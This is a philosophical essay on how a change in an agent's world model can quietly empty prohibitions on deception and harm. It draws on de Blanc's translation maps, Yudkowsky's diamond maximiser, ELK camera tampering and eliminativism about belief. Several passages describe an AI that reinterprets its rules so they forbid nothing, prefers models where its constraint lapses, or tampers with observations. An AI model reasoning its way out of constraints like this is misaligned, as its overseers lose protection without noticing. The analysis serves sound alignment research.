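# Ontology shifts and prohibitions on deception, coercion and harm

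## Prohibitions, their concepts and what a new world model can do to them

A prohibition such as "do not deceive anyone" describes the type of act it forbids in concepts from the ordinary human picture of the world. To see that this rule covers a car dealer who winds back an odometer before a sale, an agent needs the concepts of a person (the buyer), a belief (what she thinks the mileage is), falsehood, causation and intention. A physicist would describe the same events in terms of gears, light reaching a retina and electrical activity in two brains, without using any of these concepts.

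A world model's *ontology* is the set of kinds of things and relations it uses to describe the world. An agent goes through an *ontology shift* when it adopts a model that replaces, splits or merges those kinds. Its rules may then forbid different acts even if their wording stays the same, because the words now refer to different things or to nothing. Philosophers of science and of language have worked on parts of this problem for decades, mostly without considering prohibitions.

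### Deception, coercion and harm

On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Dictionaries define it more broadly, as causing someone to believe what is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) uses two cases to show that this is too broad. It would count a white object that looks red in a certain light as a deceiver, and also Steffi, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and inadvertently leaves him expecting C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers allow for inadvertent deception, but the intentional definition suits a prohibition better, since an agent can hardly refrain from something it doesn't know it is doing.

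On the traditional account, a lie requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false, and it is still a lie if nobody believes it. Deception has to succeed, but it doesn't require a statement. A tampered odometer can deceive, as can a police uniform worn by someone who is not a police officer. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner has lied without deceiving anyone about where his comrade is. The traditional definition of deception also covers any victim that can have beliefs, possibly including dogs and infants, so the scope of a prohibition on deception already depends on a theory of which things have beliefs.

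The standard case of coercion is a robber who demands a wallet and threatens to shoot. Scott Anderson, in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, assumes that everyone will agree about that case, and most recent analysis starts from it. Coercion is usually defined as getting someone to comply by means of a threat. In a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Anderson accepts a definition like this as the common core of what theorists mean by the word, but doubts that it is very useful. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off unless she complies, whereas an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she does. Telling them apart requires a *baseline*, a situation to compare hers with. The robber's victim would otherwise have walked home with both her wallet and her life, so the robber's proposal is a threat.

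Harm also requires a baseline. On a widely used but contested definition, to harm someone is to make her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Applying this definition requires a causal model of what would otherwise have happened, a measure of how well off a person is, and the same person in both the actual and the hypothetical course of events.

### Constraints and goals

The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that moral rights work as *side constraints* on action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives an example. Suppose W is about to kill three people, and A can stop him only by killing B, who has provoked nobody. If A's goal is to minimize killings, A should kill B. If A is under a constraint against killing, A may not kill B, and W is the one who wrongs the three people who die. The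 constraint would hold even if A were trying to prevent killings that A would otherwise commit later. Nozick's reason was that people lead separate lives, so when one person is made worse off to benefit others, there is no larger being that gains overall.

A constraint prohibits a type of act, whatever good the act would bring. Philosophers disagree about how firm constraints are. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2011) contrasts Roman Catholic moral theology, which traditionally holds that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person, with views on which a constraint can give way to avert a catastrophe. Nozick left open whether averting a catastrophe could justify violating a constraint.

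Goals and constraints fail differently when the agent's world model no longer includes the things they concern. Imagine a builder in a valley where everyone believes in a river god. If his only goal is to please the god and he learns that there is no god, no act can serve his goal, and he has no reason left to do one thing over another. Suppose he wants cheap power and accepts one constraint, never to offend the god by damming the river. Once he learns that there is no god, the constraint no longer rules anything out. He still wants the power, so he builds the dam.

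Let *O* be the set of acts open to an agent, *V* a score for how well each act serves its goals, and *F* the set of acts that its constraints forbid. The agent picks the act with the highest *V* among those in *O* but outside *F*. If the concept that defines *F* turns out to apply to nothing, *F* is empty and the agent picks from all of *O*. Removing the constraint can only add options, so the highest available score never falls and often rises. An owner would probably notice if an agent lost its only goal, because it would stop doing anything useful, whereas an agent that loses a constraint goes on working, perhaps better than before.

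The contrast between losing a goal and losing a constraint is clearest for an agent with a single goal. An agent with several goals that loses one still pursues the rest, so it can look much like an agent that has lost a constraint. But any agent that acts under a constraint must also have at least one goal, because a constraint gives it nothing to pursue, and that goal remains after the constraint is lost.

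The loss doesn't matter if the ban on damming the river protected only the god. But if the ban also kept water flowing to the farms downstream, the farmers have lost their protection because of a discovery that had nothing to do with them.

### Three things a shift can do to a concept

In 1974, Steven Savitt distinguished two ways one theory can replace another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* illustrates with demons and light. An *ontologically radical* change results in *reference failure*, because nothing in the new theory is close enough to the old thing to be identified with it. People once explained bizarre behaviour by demons, but modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome contain nothing that one could sensibly call a malevolent spirit, so "demon" turned out to refer to nothing. An *ontologically conservative* change results in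 *relocation*, in which the old thing has a place in the new theory, often with some revision. Physicists identified light with a form of electromagnetic radiation and never concluded that light had not existed.

In 1960, W. V. O. Quine doubted that there was any real difference between explaining mental states as bodily states and dropping them in favour of bodily states. He may have been right as far as a theory of the mind is concerned, but the difference is large for an agent under a prohibition, because the rule stays in force if its concept is explained in new terms and lapses if the concept is dropped.

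A concept can also survive with a different *extension*, the set of cases it applies to. Relocation tends to raise the question of which cases the concept now covers without answering it. For example, a photographer's darkroom has a rule that there must be no light near the film. After the discovery that light is a form of electromagnetic radiation, the photographer has to choose, as nobody did before, whether "light" means only the visible part of the spectrum or all of it. The narrow reading permits an X-ray machine that would ruin the film, while the wide reading forbids a radio that would do no damage.

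Splitting a concept has a similar effect. Paul Griffiths argued in 1997 that the everyday category of emotion lumps together automatic responses such as fear, responses like jealousy that depend more on thought, and social constructions. He thought psychologists should drop the category. Someone who accepts this argument and has promised not to play on other people's emotions must decide whether the promise covers all three kinds of state or only some of them.

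Griffiths's proposal is not a case of reference failure, though. A category can be unsuitable for science and still refer to something, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives weeds as an example. Botanists have no use for the category, which depends on what gardeners want and cuts across the natural groupings of plants, but weeds exist, and people can follow the instruction "pull up the weeds." An agent that finds no place for "person" or "choice" in its best scientific model has likewise learned only that the category is unsuitable for science. It would need a further argument to conclude that the word applies to nothing.

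### What makes a word refer to a thing

Such an argument would need an account of how words refer. *Against Arguments from Reference* (Mallon, Machery and colleagues, 2009) sets out the two main ones. On the *descriptive* theory, competent speakers associate a description with a word, and the word's *referent*, the thing it picks out, is whatever fits that description uniquely or best. If nothing comes close, the word has no referent. On the *causal-historical* theory, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, someone introduces a word for a particular thing or kind, and later speakers pick it up from earlier ones. The word keeps its referent through that chain, even if the descriptions speakers attach to it are false.

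Suppose all John has heard about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but that a man named Schmidt really did the work and Gödel stole it. On the descriptive theory, John's word "Gödel" refers to Schmidt. Kripke thought this plainly wrong, and he offered similar cases for kinds of thing. He held that if an optical illusion had fooled everyone, and the animals we call tigers really had three legs and no stripes, they would still be tigers, because those are the animals people attached the word to.

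The same discovery can therefore show that a word refers to nothing on the descriptive theory but to something real on the causal-historical theory. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, used the example of the catoblepas, which medieval writers described as a kind of bull with scales on its back, poisonous breath and a head so heavy that it always hung down. No such animal has ever lived. Their participants were told a story in which historians find that the descriptions go back to sightings of wildebeest. Given the same facts about animals, the descriptive theory implies that catoblepas never existed, so a medieval ban on hunting them would protect nothing. The causal-historical theory implies that they did exist and still roam Africa, so the ban would protect wildebeest.

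The same goes for words that matter more to a prohibition on deceiving, such as "belief". Mallon and colleagues point out that eliminative materialists, who deny that beliefs exist, rely on a descriptive theory of what the word refers to. William Lycan, who prefers the causal-historical theory, was willing to give up large parts of common sense about beliefs without concluding that people were no longer talking about beliefs.

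This might suggest that anyone who wants prohibitions to last should favour the causal-historical theory. I̶t̶ That would be too quick.

On Putnam's imaginary planet Twin Earth, a liquid looks and tastes like water and fills the rivers, but it has a different chemical make-up. Most philosophers of language, following Putnam, deny that it is water. If they are right, the rule "do not poison the water" would leave a visitor free to poison what everyone there drinks. On the descriptive theory, the rule would cover that liquid too. The causal-historical theory also needs some limit on how wrong speakers can be about a thing and still refer to it. Without one, "demon" might refer to Tourette's syndrome, if cases of it first led people to use the word.

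Ordinary speakers don't settle the matter either. Devitt and Porter asked 80 people what textbooks should say about the catoblepas. Of the 53 whose answers were clear enough to classify, 30 treated the animals as real and 23 as non-existent. When people judged a single statement, 34 of 38 agreed that catoblepas were real animals that medieval writers had falsely described, while 33 of 40 others agreed that catoblepas did not really exist. When 62 people judged both statements, half contradicted themselves. Devitt and Porter had hoped to vindicate the causal-historical theory, but concluded that some natural kind terms are probably descriptive, some causal-historical, and some ambiguous or mixed.

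They also came to doubt their own test, because the word was new to the participants and the story was odd. "Person" and "deceive" are familiar words, so the numbers may be different for them. But a 1996 experiment they review used "cat" and other common words in equally strange stories, and many of the answers also went against the causal-historical theory.

The most useful finding for prohibitions is that context affects how people interpret natural kind terms. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argue in *Ambiguous Reference* that such a term can take either reading, depending on the conversation. Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Joshua Knobe found in 2020 that people rely more on surface properties when they classify something in a legal setting, and more on deep structure in a scientific one. The experiments concerned natural kinds, so applying the finding to moral rules is an extrapolation.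 If it does hold there, an agent that uses the scientific reading of a word to interpret a rule may already be misreading the rule.

Mallon and colleagues argue more generally that philosophers should stop deriving conclusions about what exists from theories of reference, because the main evidence for those theories is intuitions about cases like Gödel's, which vary across cultures and individuals. An agent that reasons "nothing fits the description of a belief, so I cannot be deceiving anyone" is deriving that kind of conclusion from a theory of reference.

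The problem applies to AI because developers give AI systems prohibitions in ordinary language, and a system that keeps learning, or its successor, may come to model the world in other terms. In 2011, Peter de Blanc proposed a method for carrying an artificial agent's goals across such a change. The discussion site LessWrong calls the change an "ontological crisis" and warns that it could go undetected until something goes wrong. That risk is probably greater when the change affects a prohibition, because the system would still pursue its goals as competently as before.

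## Translating a goal between two models: the corridor and the diamond

Programmers can write a goal by hand only in terms they understand. In de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), the goal is a *utility function*, which gives each state in the agent's model a number for how desirable it is. If the agent switches to a better model, the function has no numbers for the new states. De Blanc keeps the old function and adds a *translation map*, which gives the probability that each new state corresponds to each old one. The agent can then score a new state by translating it into the old model.

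### The corridor

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves to some state, and the agent receives an observation. For each action *x*, a *transition matrix* Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. An *output matrix* A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The possible actions and observations depend on the agent's body, so they stay the same when the model changes.

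In his example, a robot believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, so squares 2 and 3 look the same to it. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

The translation map φ has a column for each of the five new squares, listing the probability that it corresponds to each of the four old ones. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U∘φ, which translates first and then scores. A new square that is equally likely to correspond to an old square worth 1 or one worth 0 gets a score of 0.5.

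To find φ, de Blanc looks for a way to make each model able to stand in for the other. This takes a second map in the opposite direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ even though it may not be an exact inverse. Suppose the robot is on a new square and moves right. It can predict the result with the new model, or it can translate its position into the old model, move right there, and translate the result back. The two predictions should agree as closely as possible. The maps he chooses are the ones that minimise this sum:

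Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over the columns of each matrix. It is zero if the two match and infinite if the approximation rules out something that can happen. The first term compares moves in the new model with the same moves made by way of the old model, and the second compares what the robot would see on a new square with what the old model predicts after translation. The last two terms make the same comparisons with the models swapped. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each observation term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. The paper's text describes the version above.)

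De Blanc used a hill-climbing search, which starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that lower the sum. In the best of ten runs, the ends of the new corridor corresponded to the ends of the old one, new square 2 corresponded to old square 2, and new square 4 corresponded to old square 3. The new middle square corresponded to old square 2 with probability 0.503 and to old square 3 with probability 0.496.

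The middle square splits between old squares 2 and 3 because the old model needs both to predict the robot's moves. If the robot moves left from the middle, it lands on new square 2, which the old model can predict only if the middle is old square 3. If the robot moves right, it lands on new square 4, which the old model can predict only if the middle is old square 2. Ruling out either old square would make the sum infinite. The corridor is symmetric, so the exact answer is probably one half each, and the small difference is probably left over from the search.

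The translated goal gives the new right end a score of 1 and every other square 0, as most people would want. This works because the robot can see when it is at the right end, which leaves little doubt about what that square corresponds to in the other model. De Blanc also reports that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. His figures support this for the ends but not for the new middle square. A round trip from there returns to it with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to end on new square 2 (0.360) or new square 4 (0.355).

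De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. In a 2011 LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader asked why he had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and another thought it was too early to look for an algorithm while so many philosophical questions were open.

### A forbidden square

*Ontological Crises* (2018), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, points out that writers on the subject tend to choose examples where it is fairly obvious what people would want. The goal in the corridor is one of these, but it is less obvious what people would want from a prohibition in the same corridor. De Blanc's paper doesn't consider one, so what follows extends his example.

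Suppose the programmers tell the robot never to stand on square 3, because the floor there is weak. The same map can translate both the goal and the ban:

| New square | Corresponding old square | Score for the goal "stand on old square 4" | Probability that the ban on old square 3 applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
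| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The ban clearly covers new square 4, and it covers the new middle square with probability 0.496. If the robot instead had the goal of standing on old square 3, this probability would cause no problem. The robot would give new square 4 a score of 1 and the middle square 0.496, and it would go to new square 4, because picking the best option only requires a ranking. To follow a ban, the robot has to decide which squares it may stand on, so it needs a threshold probability above which the ban applies. The old rule didn't include a threshold because in the old model every square either was square 3 or wasn't.

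A threshold of one half would permit the middle square by a margin of 0.004, but it would forbid the same square if the ban were on old square 2, which would cover it with probability 0.503. The corridor is symmetric, so the two bans should have the same effect on the middle square, and the difference is probably just leftover error in the search. A threshold near zero would be more cautious, but searches also leave stray probabilities (φ⁻¹ has entries of 0.001 and 0.014), and in a large model the threshold could then forbid a great many harmless things.

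Instead of using a threshold, the robot could subtract a penalty proportional to the probability. But the ban would then no longer work as a constraint, because a large enough reward for standing on the middle square would outweigh the penalty.

More evidence about the corridor's layout wouldn't help either. The robot already knows which new square it is on, and the 0.496 only describes how the two models correspond. Knowing where the weak floor is would help. It is under new square 3 if the programmers found it by counting three squares from the left end, and under new square 4 if they counted it as the second square from the right. In the first case, a threshold of one half would keep the robot off a sound square and let it stand on the weak one. But de Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, and the programmers' reason for the ban isn't part of that structure.

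### The diamond maximiser

In the corridor example, the programmers can read both models. Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a harder case in *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a reference site he started. He imagines programmers with unlimited computing power who want a machine to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal looks easy to define, since they can count the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

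However, the programmers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of. They can say that a carbon atom has six protons in its nucleus and that protons consist of quarks, but quarks may consist of something else. Yudkowsky calls this an *unknown substrate*. Even programmers who knew all of physics might be unable to find the diamonds in the machine's model, because the machine may have learned a program that predicts its camera images very well but has no label on the part that stands for carbon. He calls this an *unknown representation*.

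Yudkowsky thinks the machine will probably find a more efficient way to represent what it already knows long before it discovers new physics. Code that looks for diamonds in the old format would then fail to find them. Code that looks for forbidden acts could fail in the same way, so a prohibition could stop working even if the machine had learned nothing new about the world.

Yudkowsky illustrates an unknown substrate by imagining programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build a machine that considers only universes made of indivisible atoms, and its goal is to maximise the number of carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. Then it sees the results of nuclear physics experiments. A sensible person would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus of six protons with electrons around it, and would go on making diamonds. The machine can't do this, because none of its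 hypotheses includes a nucleus. Its simplest remaining hypothesis is that a gigantic computer, built of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to its camera. It therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer, and it's unclear what it would do in ours.

Yudkowsky discusses only the goal, but a rule against burning diamonds would fail too. The machine would believe every diamond it saw was part of the simulation, so it could burn them all without breaking the rule as it understood it. "Diamond" would still refer to something in its model, but only to things far out of its reach.

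Even the sensible response leaves a decision to make. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons. Carbon-14 nuclei have eight, which makes them heavier, but carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds. A definition from before the discovery of neutrons doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Yudkowsky compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone could know all the relevant facts about chimpanzee brains and still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees. So redefining "person" in terms of brain regions is a moral decision, and it changes what a rule against harming persons forbids.

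If several things in the new model could be diamond, Yudkowsky would rather have the machine ask its programmers than act on a weighted mixture of the candidates. Asking would also be better than any threshold for the robot in the corridor. But the machine has to find its programmers in the new model, and the concept "programmer" may have shifted too. A commenter on the article replies that the machine can relearn what a programmer is the way it first did. That seems right if it learned from examples. It wouldn't work if the programmers wrote the definition by hand, but the commenter thinks hand-written definitions are a dead end anyway.

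### The pointers problem

People's values also depend on their models of the world. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth describes this in terms of *latent variables*, quantities that a model infers rather than observes directly. Someone who sees a friend smile infers that the friend is happy. She wants her friend to be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied if the friend only looked happy. She may also care about the happiness of strangers she will never see.

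If an AI that tries to help her uses her model, it will make bad predictions wherever she is wrong about the world. If it uses its own model, the things she cares about may have no counterpart there, as when somebody wants ghosts to be happy. Wentworth's problem is to work out what in the world, if anything, a person's latent variables correspond to, and what "correspond" means. The problem also matters for prohibitions, because a rule against deception is about beliefs, which nobody can observe directly.

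Abram Demski's *Clarifications/Variations* (2021), a follow-up to Wentworth's post, gives a more realistic example. People talk about depression as a single cause of various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other. Suppose an AI models the separate problems and has no variable for depression. People who ask it to cure depression want it neither to persuade them that depression is gone nor to fall back on their cruder model.

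Demski thinks it is nearly right to treat this as translation. But there may be no good translation, and then the AI should fail safely rather than use the best one it can find. De Blanc's search always returns some map, but the sum it minimises indicates how poor the fit is. An agent could therefore refuse to rely on a map if the sum were too large, though somebody would have to set the threshold.

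Demski would let the people whose concept it is set the standard. A patient can come to trust a psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed she is more than her own, even if she doesn't understand the psychiatrist's theory. Similarly, the AI should use models that people believe are good at tracking what they care about. Wentworth has since looked for concepts that different models can be expected to share, but *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) still finds too few examples worked out with any precision.

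### Attempts to avoid translation

A Bayesian agent starts with a *prior*, which is a set of hypotheses with a probability for each, and evidence only shifts probability among them. If its utility function applies to every hypothesis in the prior, it never abandons its ontology and has no crisis. Yudkowsky's machine also avoids a crisis and keeps a well-defined goal, but it fails to do what its programmers wanted.

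Vanessa Kosoy proposes a better version of a fixed ontology in a review of Wentworth's post. The programmers write one deliberately loose model and define the rewards in it. Every detailed hypothesis in the agent's prior must include a map from its states to the loose model's states, and each detailed state gets the reward of the loose state it maps to. This is like de Blanc's U∘φ, except that the map is exact and the agent has it from the start.

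Requiring an exact map can make some instructions impossible to express. There is no exact map from the five-square corridor to the four-square one, because the middle square would have to be both old square 2 and old square 3. The programmers could use a looser model with just a left end, an interior and a right end, which fits both corridors. They could then still tell the robot to stand at the right end, but not to keep off square 3.

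Another way to avoid translation is to define utility over the agent's observations, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because observations are only a proxy for what programmers care about, and the agent may manipulate them. An agent whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds can put pictures in front of its own camera. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same danger in a system that chooses plans by how good the future will look on camera, since it could choose a plan that tampers with the cameras.

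Asking people to judge the pictures doesn't remove the danger. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. People give low ranks to worlds where they notice mass graves in the news, and the AI concludes that killings should stay out of the news. A prohibition on observations would be even easier to get around, because an agent that must never see itself harm anyone can comply by looking away.

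In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski questions whether preferences need a bottom-level ontology. He argues against what he calls *reductive utility*, the view that a rational agent's utility is a computable function of complete physical states of the universe. On this view, if the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about consciousness, its utility function must contain a procedure for detecting consciousness in arrangements of quarks. Demski prefers a framework from Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which agents assign probabilities and values directly to events such as "my friend is happy". No event has to describe the world completely, and tables and quarks have the same status, since the agent infers both from experience.

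In this framework, a rule against deception could apply directly to the event that someone is deceived, without being defined in terms of quarks. But Kosoy, reviewing Demski's post, objects that this is at best a hint of a solution, because it doesn't explain what language describes the events or how their values change as the agent learns. The framework requires an event's value to equal the probability-weighted average value of the cases it divides into. If making a carbon atom is worth 1, then the weighted average for carbon-12 and carbon-14 must be 1, but carbon-14 alone could be worth 1 or nothing, so an agent that keeps the old concept still has to decide how to value the new cases.

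Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, doubts that ontology identification is a single problem. Some shifts are fairly easy because a *bridge law* connects the old concept to the new one, as when physicists explained heat by the motion of molecules. Others are harder because many different physical states can realise the same thing, as different patterns of brain activity can all be pain. Pärnpuu thinks shifts are hardest when the old and new theories share no concepts that would allow a translation. He treats changes of context separately, including social ones such as a change in who counts as a person.

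Pärnpuu allows that a single theory may eventually cover all these cases, and says that most real cases are mixtures. Still, the distinctions are a reason not to expect too much from success in translating "carbon" between models, since physicists can define a carbon atom in nuclear terms but have no comparable definition of "person".

One of Pärnpuu's remedies would be dangerous if applied to a prohibition. If an agent's environment is wider or narrower than expected, he suggests that the agent compare how well it achieves its goal under the old and new models, and keep the model that gives the better result. An agent that did the same with a prohibition would favour models in which the rule applies to nothing, because it could never break the rule under those models.

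## Deception if there are no beliefs

Physicists can define carbon in terms of nuclei, but some philosophers expect neuroscientists to find nothing that corresponds to a belief. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Paul Churchland (1981) argued that *folk psychology*, the everyday explanation of behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions, is probably a false theory, and that beliefs may turn out to be no more real than demons. If there are no beliefs, a rule against deception forbids nothing, because deception on the traditional definition requires a false belief.

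### Churchland's case against belief

Churchland starts from how people predict each other's behavior. If a woman wants a car that will last, and believes that cars with low mileage last longer, we expect her to pay more for a low-mileage car unless she has conflicting desires. He treats such expectations as rough laws with the same form as the laws of physics, in which "believes that p" takes a proposition just as "has a mass of n kilograms" takes a number. On his view, "belief", like "mass", gets its meaning from the laws it appears in, so if those laws are badly wrong, the word may not refer to anything.

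Paul Churchland thinks folk psychology is probably badly wrong. He argues that it explains little or nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how someone catches a ball on the run. It has particular trouble with learning, because it treats learning as storing and rearranging sentence-like states, yet infants and animals learn without language. It has hardly improved since Sophocles, and people apply it to fewer things than they used to. They once explained storms by the fury of the sea, but now they apply such explanations literally only to humans and other higher animals.

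Churchland considers folk psychology's poor fit with the rest of science even more damaging. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience support one another and already explain a good deal about perception and movement, but none of them has a place for beliefs. He compares folk psychology to alchemy when modern chemistry was taking shape. But he claims only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination, and allows that scientists might still find something to identify beliefs with.

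Stephen Stich made a different case in 1983, arguing that people's practice of sorting beliefs by what they are about is too vague for a science of the mind and doesn't work for very young children or people with mental illness. One of his examples was Mrs. T, an elderly woman with severe memory loss who could still say that President McKinley had been assassinated but couldn't say whether he was dead. Stich wanted psychologists to classify mental states by their form and their causes and effects instead.

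As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and Stich accepted, this doesn't show that beliefs are unreal. At most, it shows that "belief" is a word like "weed". A rule against deception would then still apply, though its boundaries would be vague. If someone told Mrs. T a false story about McKinley, there might be no fact about whether she believed it, and so no fact about whether the speaker had deceived her.

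### From a false theory to an empty rule

Only Churchland's stronger conclusion, that beliefs don't exist, would leave the rule against deception with nothing to forbid. Some philosophers resist this conclusion by denying that folk psychology is a theory. On one view, we predict other people by imagining ourselves in their position and seeing what we would decide. But the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this doesn't show beliefs exist, since something can fail to exist without being part of a scientific theory, as cherubs do. Eliminativism can be true as long as the concept of belief sets some requirements that nothing comes close to meeting.

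Folk psychology's poor record is weaker evidence against it than Churchland suggests. A theory that leaves out sleep is incomplete, but it may be right about what it covers. A rule against deception relies on only a small part of folk psychology, roughly that people take in false information and act on it. That part is reliable enough that car dealers can make money by winding back odometers. Churchland would reply that phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, also seemed to explain a lot. But chemists gave up phlogiston when they had a better theory of burning, whereas Churchland could only sketch what might replace folk psychology.

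*Functionalists* answer the complaint about neuroscience by saying that "belief" describes what a state does, whatever it is made of. Churchland replies by comparing this to a defence of alchemy. Alchemists explained the shine of metals by a spirit called mercury. A stubborn alchemist could have said that "ensouled by mercury" only meant a tendency to shine, to melt when heated and so on, and chemists could then never have refuted him. Churchland concludes that the functionalist defence would protect any theory, however bad.

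He is right that this defence can't show that folk psychology is good science, but it might be good enough for a prohibition. If a guild had banned its members from melting down anything ensouled by mercury, they could use the alchemist's new definition to identify the banned objects, which would be much the same as before.

William Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon made a more specific argument for elimination in 1990. They considered artificial neural networks that store everything they have learned across the same set of connections, so that no separate part stands for any one fact. If brains work like this, nothing in the buyer's head is the belief that the car has low mileage. Some critics replied that a sophisticated enough analysis can pick out the stored facts, and others replied that folk psychology never required beliefs to be separate parts.

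Even if folk psychology is false, concluding that there are no beliefs requires a theory of reference that settles how wrong a theory can be before its terms refer to nothing. In the 1990s Stich, who had once argued for elimination, came to doubt that anyone could settle this in a principled way. His doubt counts equally against people who are sure that beliefs exist. If he is right, an agent that claims to have discovered that there are no beliefs has partly decided how to use the word "belief".

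Many critics say that eliminative materialism refutes itself. They argue that to assert something is to express a belief, so Churchland can't assert that there are no beliefs unless he has one. Churchland answers that this assumes the account of assertion he rejects. In the seventeenth century, he says, people thought a vital spirit distinguished living things from dead ones. Someone could have "refuted" a sceptic in the same way, by arguing that if the sceptic had no vital spirit, he must be dead and his words meaningless.

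That answer deals with the simple version of the charge, but Paul Boghossian has a more difficult one. He argues that the reasons for denying that beliefs are about anything apply just as well to sentences. In that case no sentence is true or false, including "beliefs are unreal". Michael Devitt and Georges Rey reply that eliminativists could try to explain language without using truth conditions. They think the difficulty of doing so makes eliminativism implausible, though not incoherent. If Boghossian is right that the reasons also apply to sentences, they would undermine even a simpler rule against making false statements, since no statement would be false.

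Whether a rule against deception could be restated without beliefs depends on what replaces them. In one of Churchland's scenarios, neuroscientists describe a person's thoughts as solid shapes in a space of four or five dimensions, and the sentences she would confidently assent to are one-dimensional projections of those shapes. This theory has no beliefs, but a rule could still forbid causing people to assent to false sentences. In a more radical scenario, people replace natural language with a system whose expressions are neither true nor false, so the restated rule would fail too. Churchland expects people to rebuild their norms in the terms of the new science, but he doesn't work out what would become of a rule against deception.

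Planning a fraud gives a more practical reason to doubt that the rule against deception would lapse. A dealer who winds back an odometer expects the false reading to make the buyer pay more. An agent that planned the same fraud in purely neuroscientific terms would have to predict that the reading would cause some state in her brain that leads her to pay more. That state plays the same role in the agent's plan as her false belief about the mileage does in the dealer's. The agent can refuse to call the state a belief, but it can hardly rely on it while holding that nothing in its model corresponds to her being deceived.

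### Belief as a real pattern

Daniel Dennett thinks beliefs are real without being separate parts of the brain. On his account, someone has a belief if others can reliably predict her behaviour by treating her as a rational agent who has it. In his 1991 paper *Real Patterns*, he counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every detail. He illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A group of cells called a glider seems to travel across the grid. Gliders don't appear in the rules, but recognising them makes it far easier to predict what the grid will do.

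Dennett had earlier imagined Martians who could predict everything humans do from physics alone. He thought they would still miss something objective. When a man orders shares by telephone, countless different movements of his lips or fingers would have placed the same order, and the Martians wouldn't see what those movements have in common. An agent with a very detailed physical model of the world could be in the same position. If Dennett is right, a model that leaves out beliefs is incomplete, and an agent using it could still deceive people.

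*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) applies Dennett's test to language models. For example, if a programmer concludes that Google's Gemini "thinks" he is using a different software tool from the one he is actually using, he knows what to add to his next prompt. The paper mentions a rival view, on which believing something requires an internal structure that represents it, such as a sentence in a language of thought. The networks that Ramsey, Stich and Garon described would cast doubt on the existence of beliefs under the rival view but not under Dennett's.

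On Dennett's account, the rule against deception still applies, but it covers more cases. He was willing to attribute very simple beliefs even to a thermostat. If he is right, someone who holds a lamp to a thermostat to make it switch off the heating has given it a false belief. Few people who accept a rule against deception intend it to cover thermostats, so somebody would have to decide how complex a pattern of behaviour must be before the rule applies.

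### Mental states in criminal law

Lawyers have a version of this dispute, because most serious crimes require a mental state such as intention or knowledge. In *Determinism and the Death of Folk Psychology* (2008), the law professor Stephen Morse defends the law's reliance on folk psychology. He argues that legal rules guide people by giving them reasons to act, which only works if people can reason from rules and their intentions affect what they do. The opposing view, which he calls the *No Action Thesis*, is that intentions are stories people make up about what their brains have already done.

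Much of the debate concerns Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which people moved a finger whenever they liked. Libet found electrical activity in the relevant brain area about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and 350 to 400 milliseconds before people were aware of intending to move. Morse replies that some brain activity has to precede conscious experience, and that this activity may reflect an urge rather than a decision. He also doubts that moving a finger for no reason is much like deciding whether to harm someone. Other experiments show that people can be wrong about whether their intentions caused an outcome, but Morse points out that these laboratory tricks don't show that intentions never cause anything.

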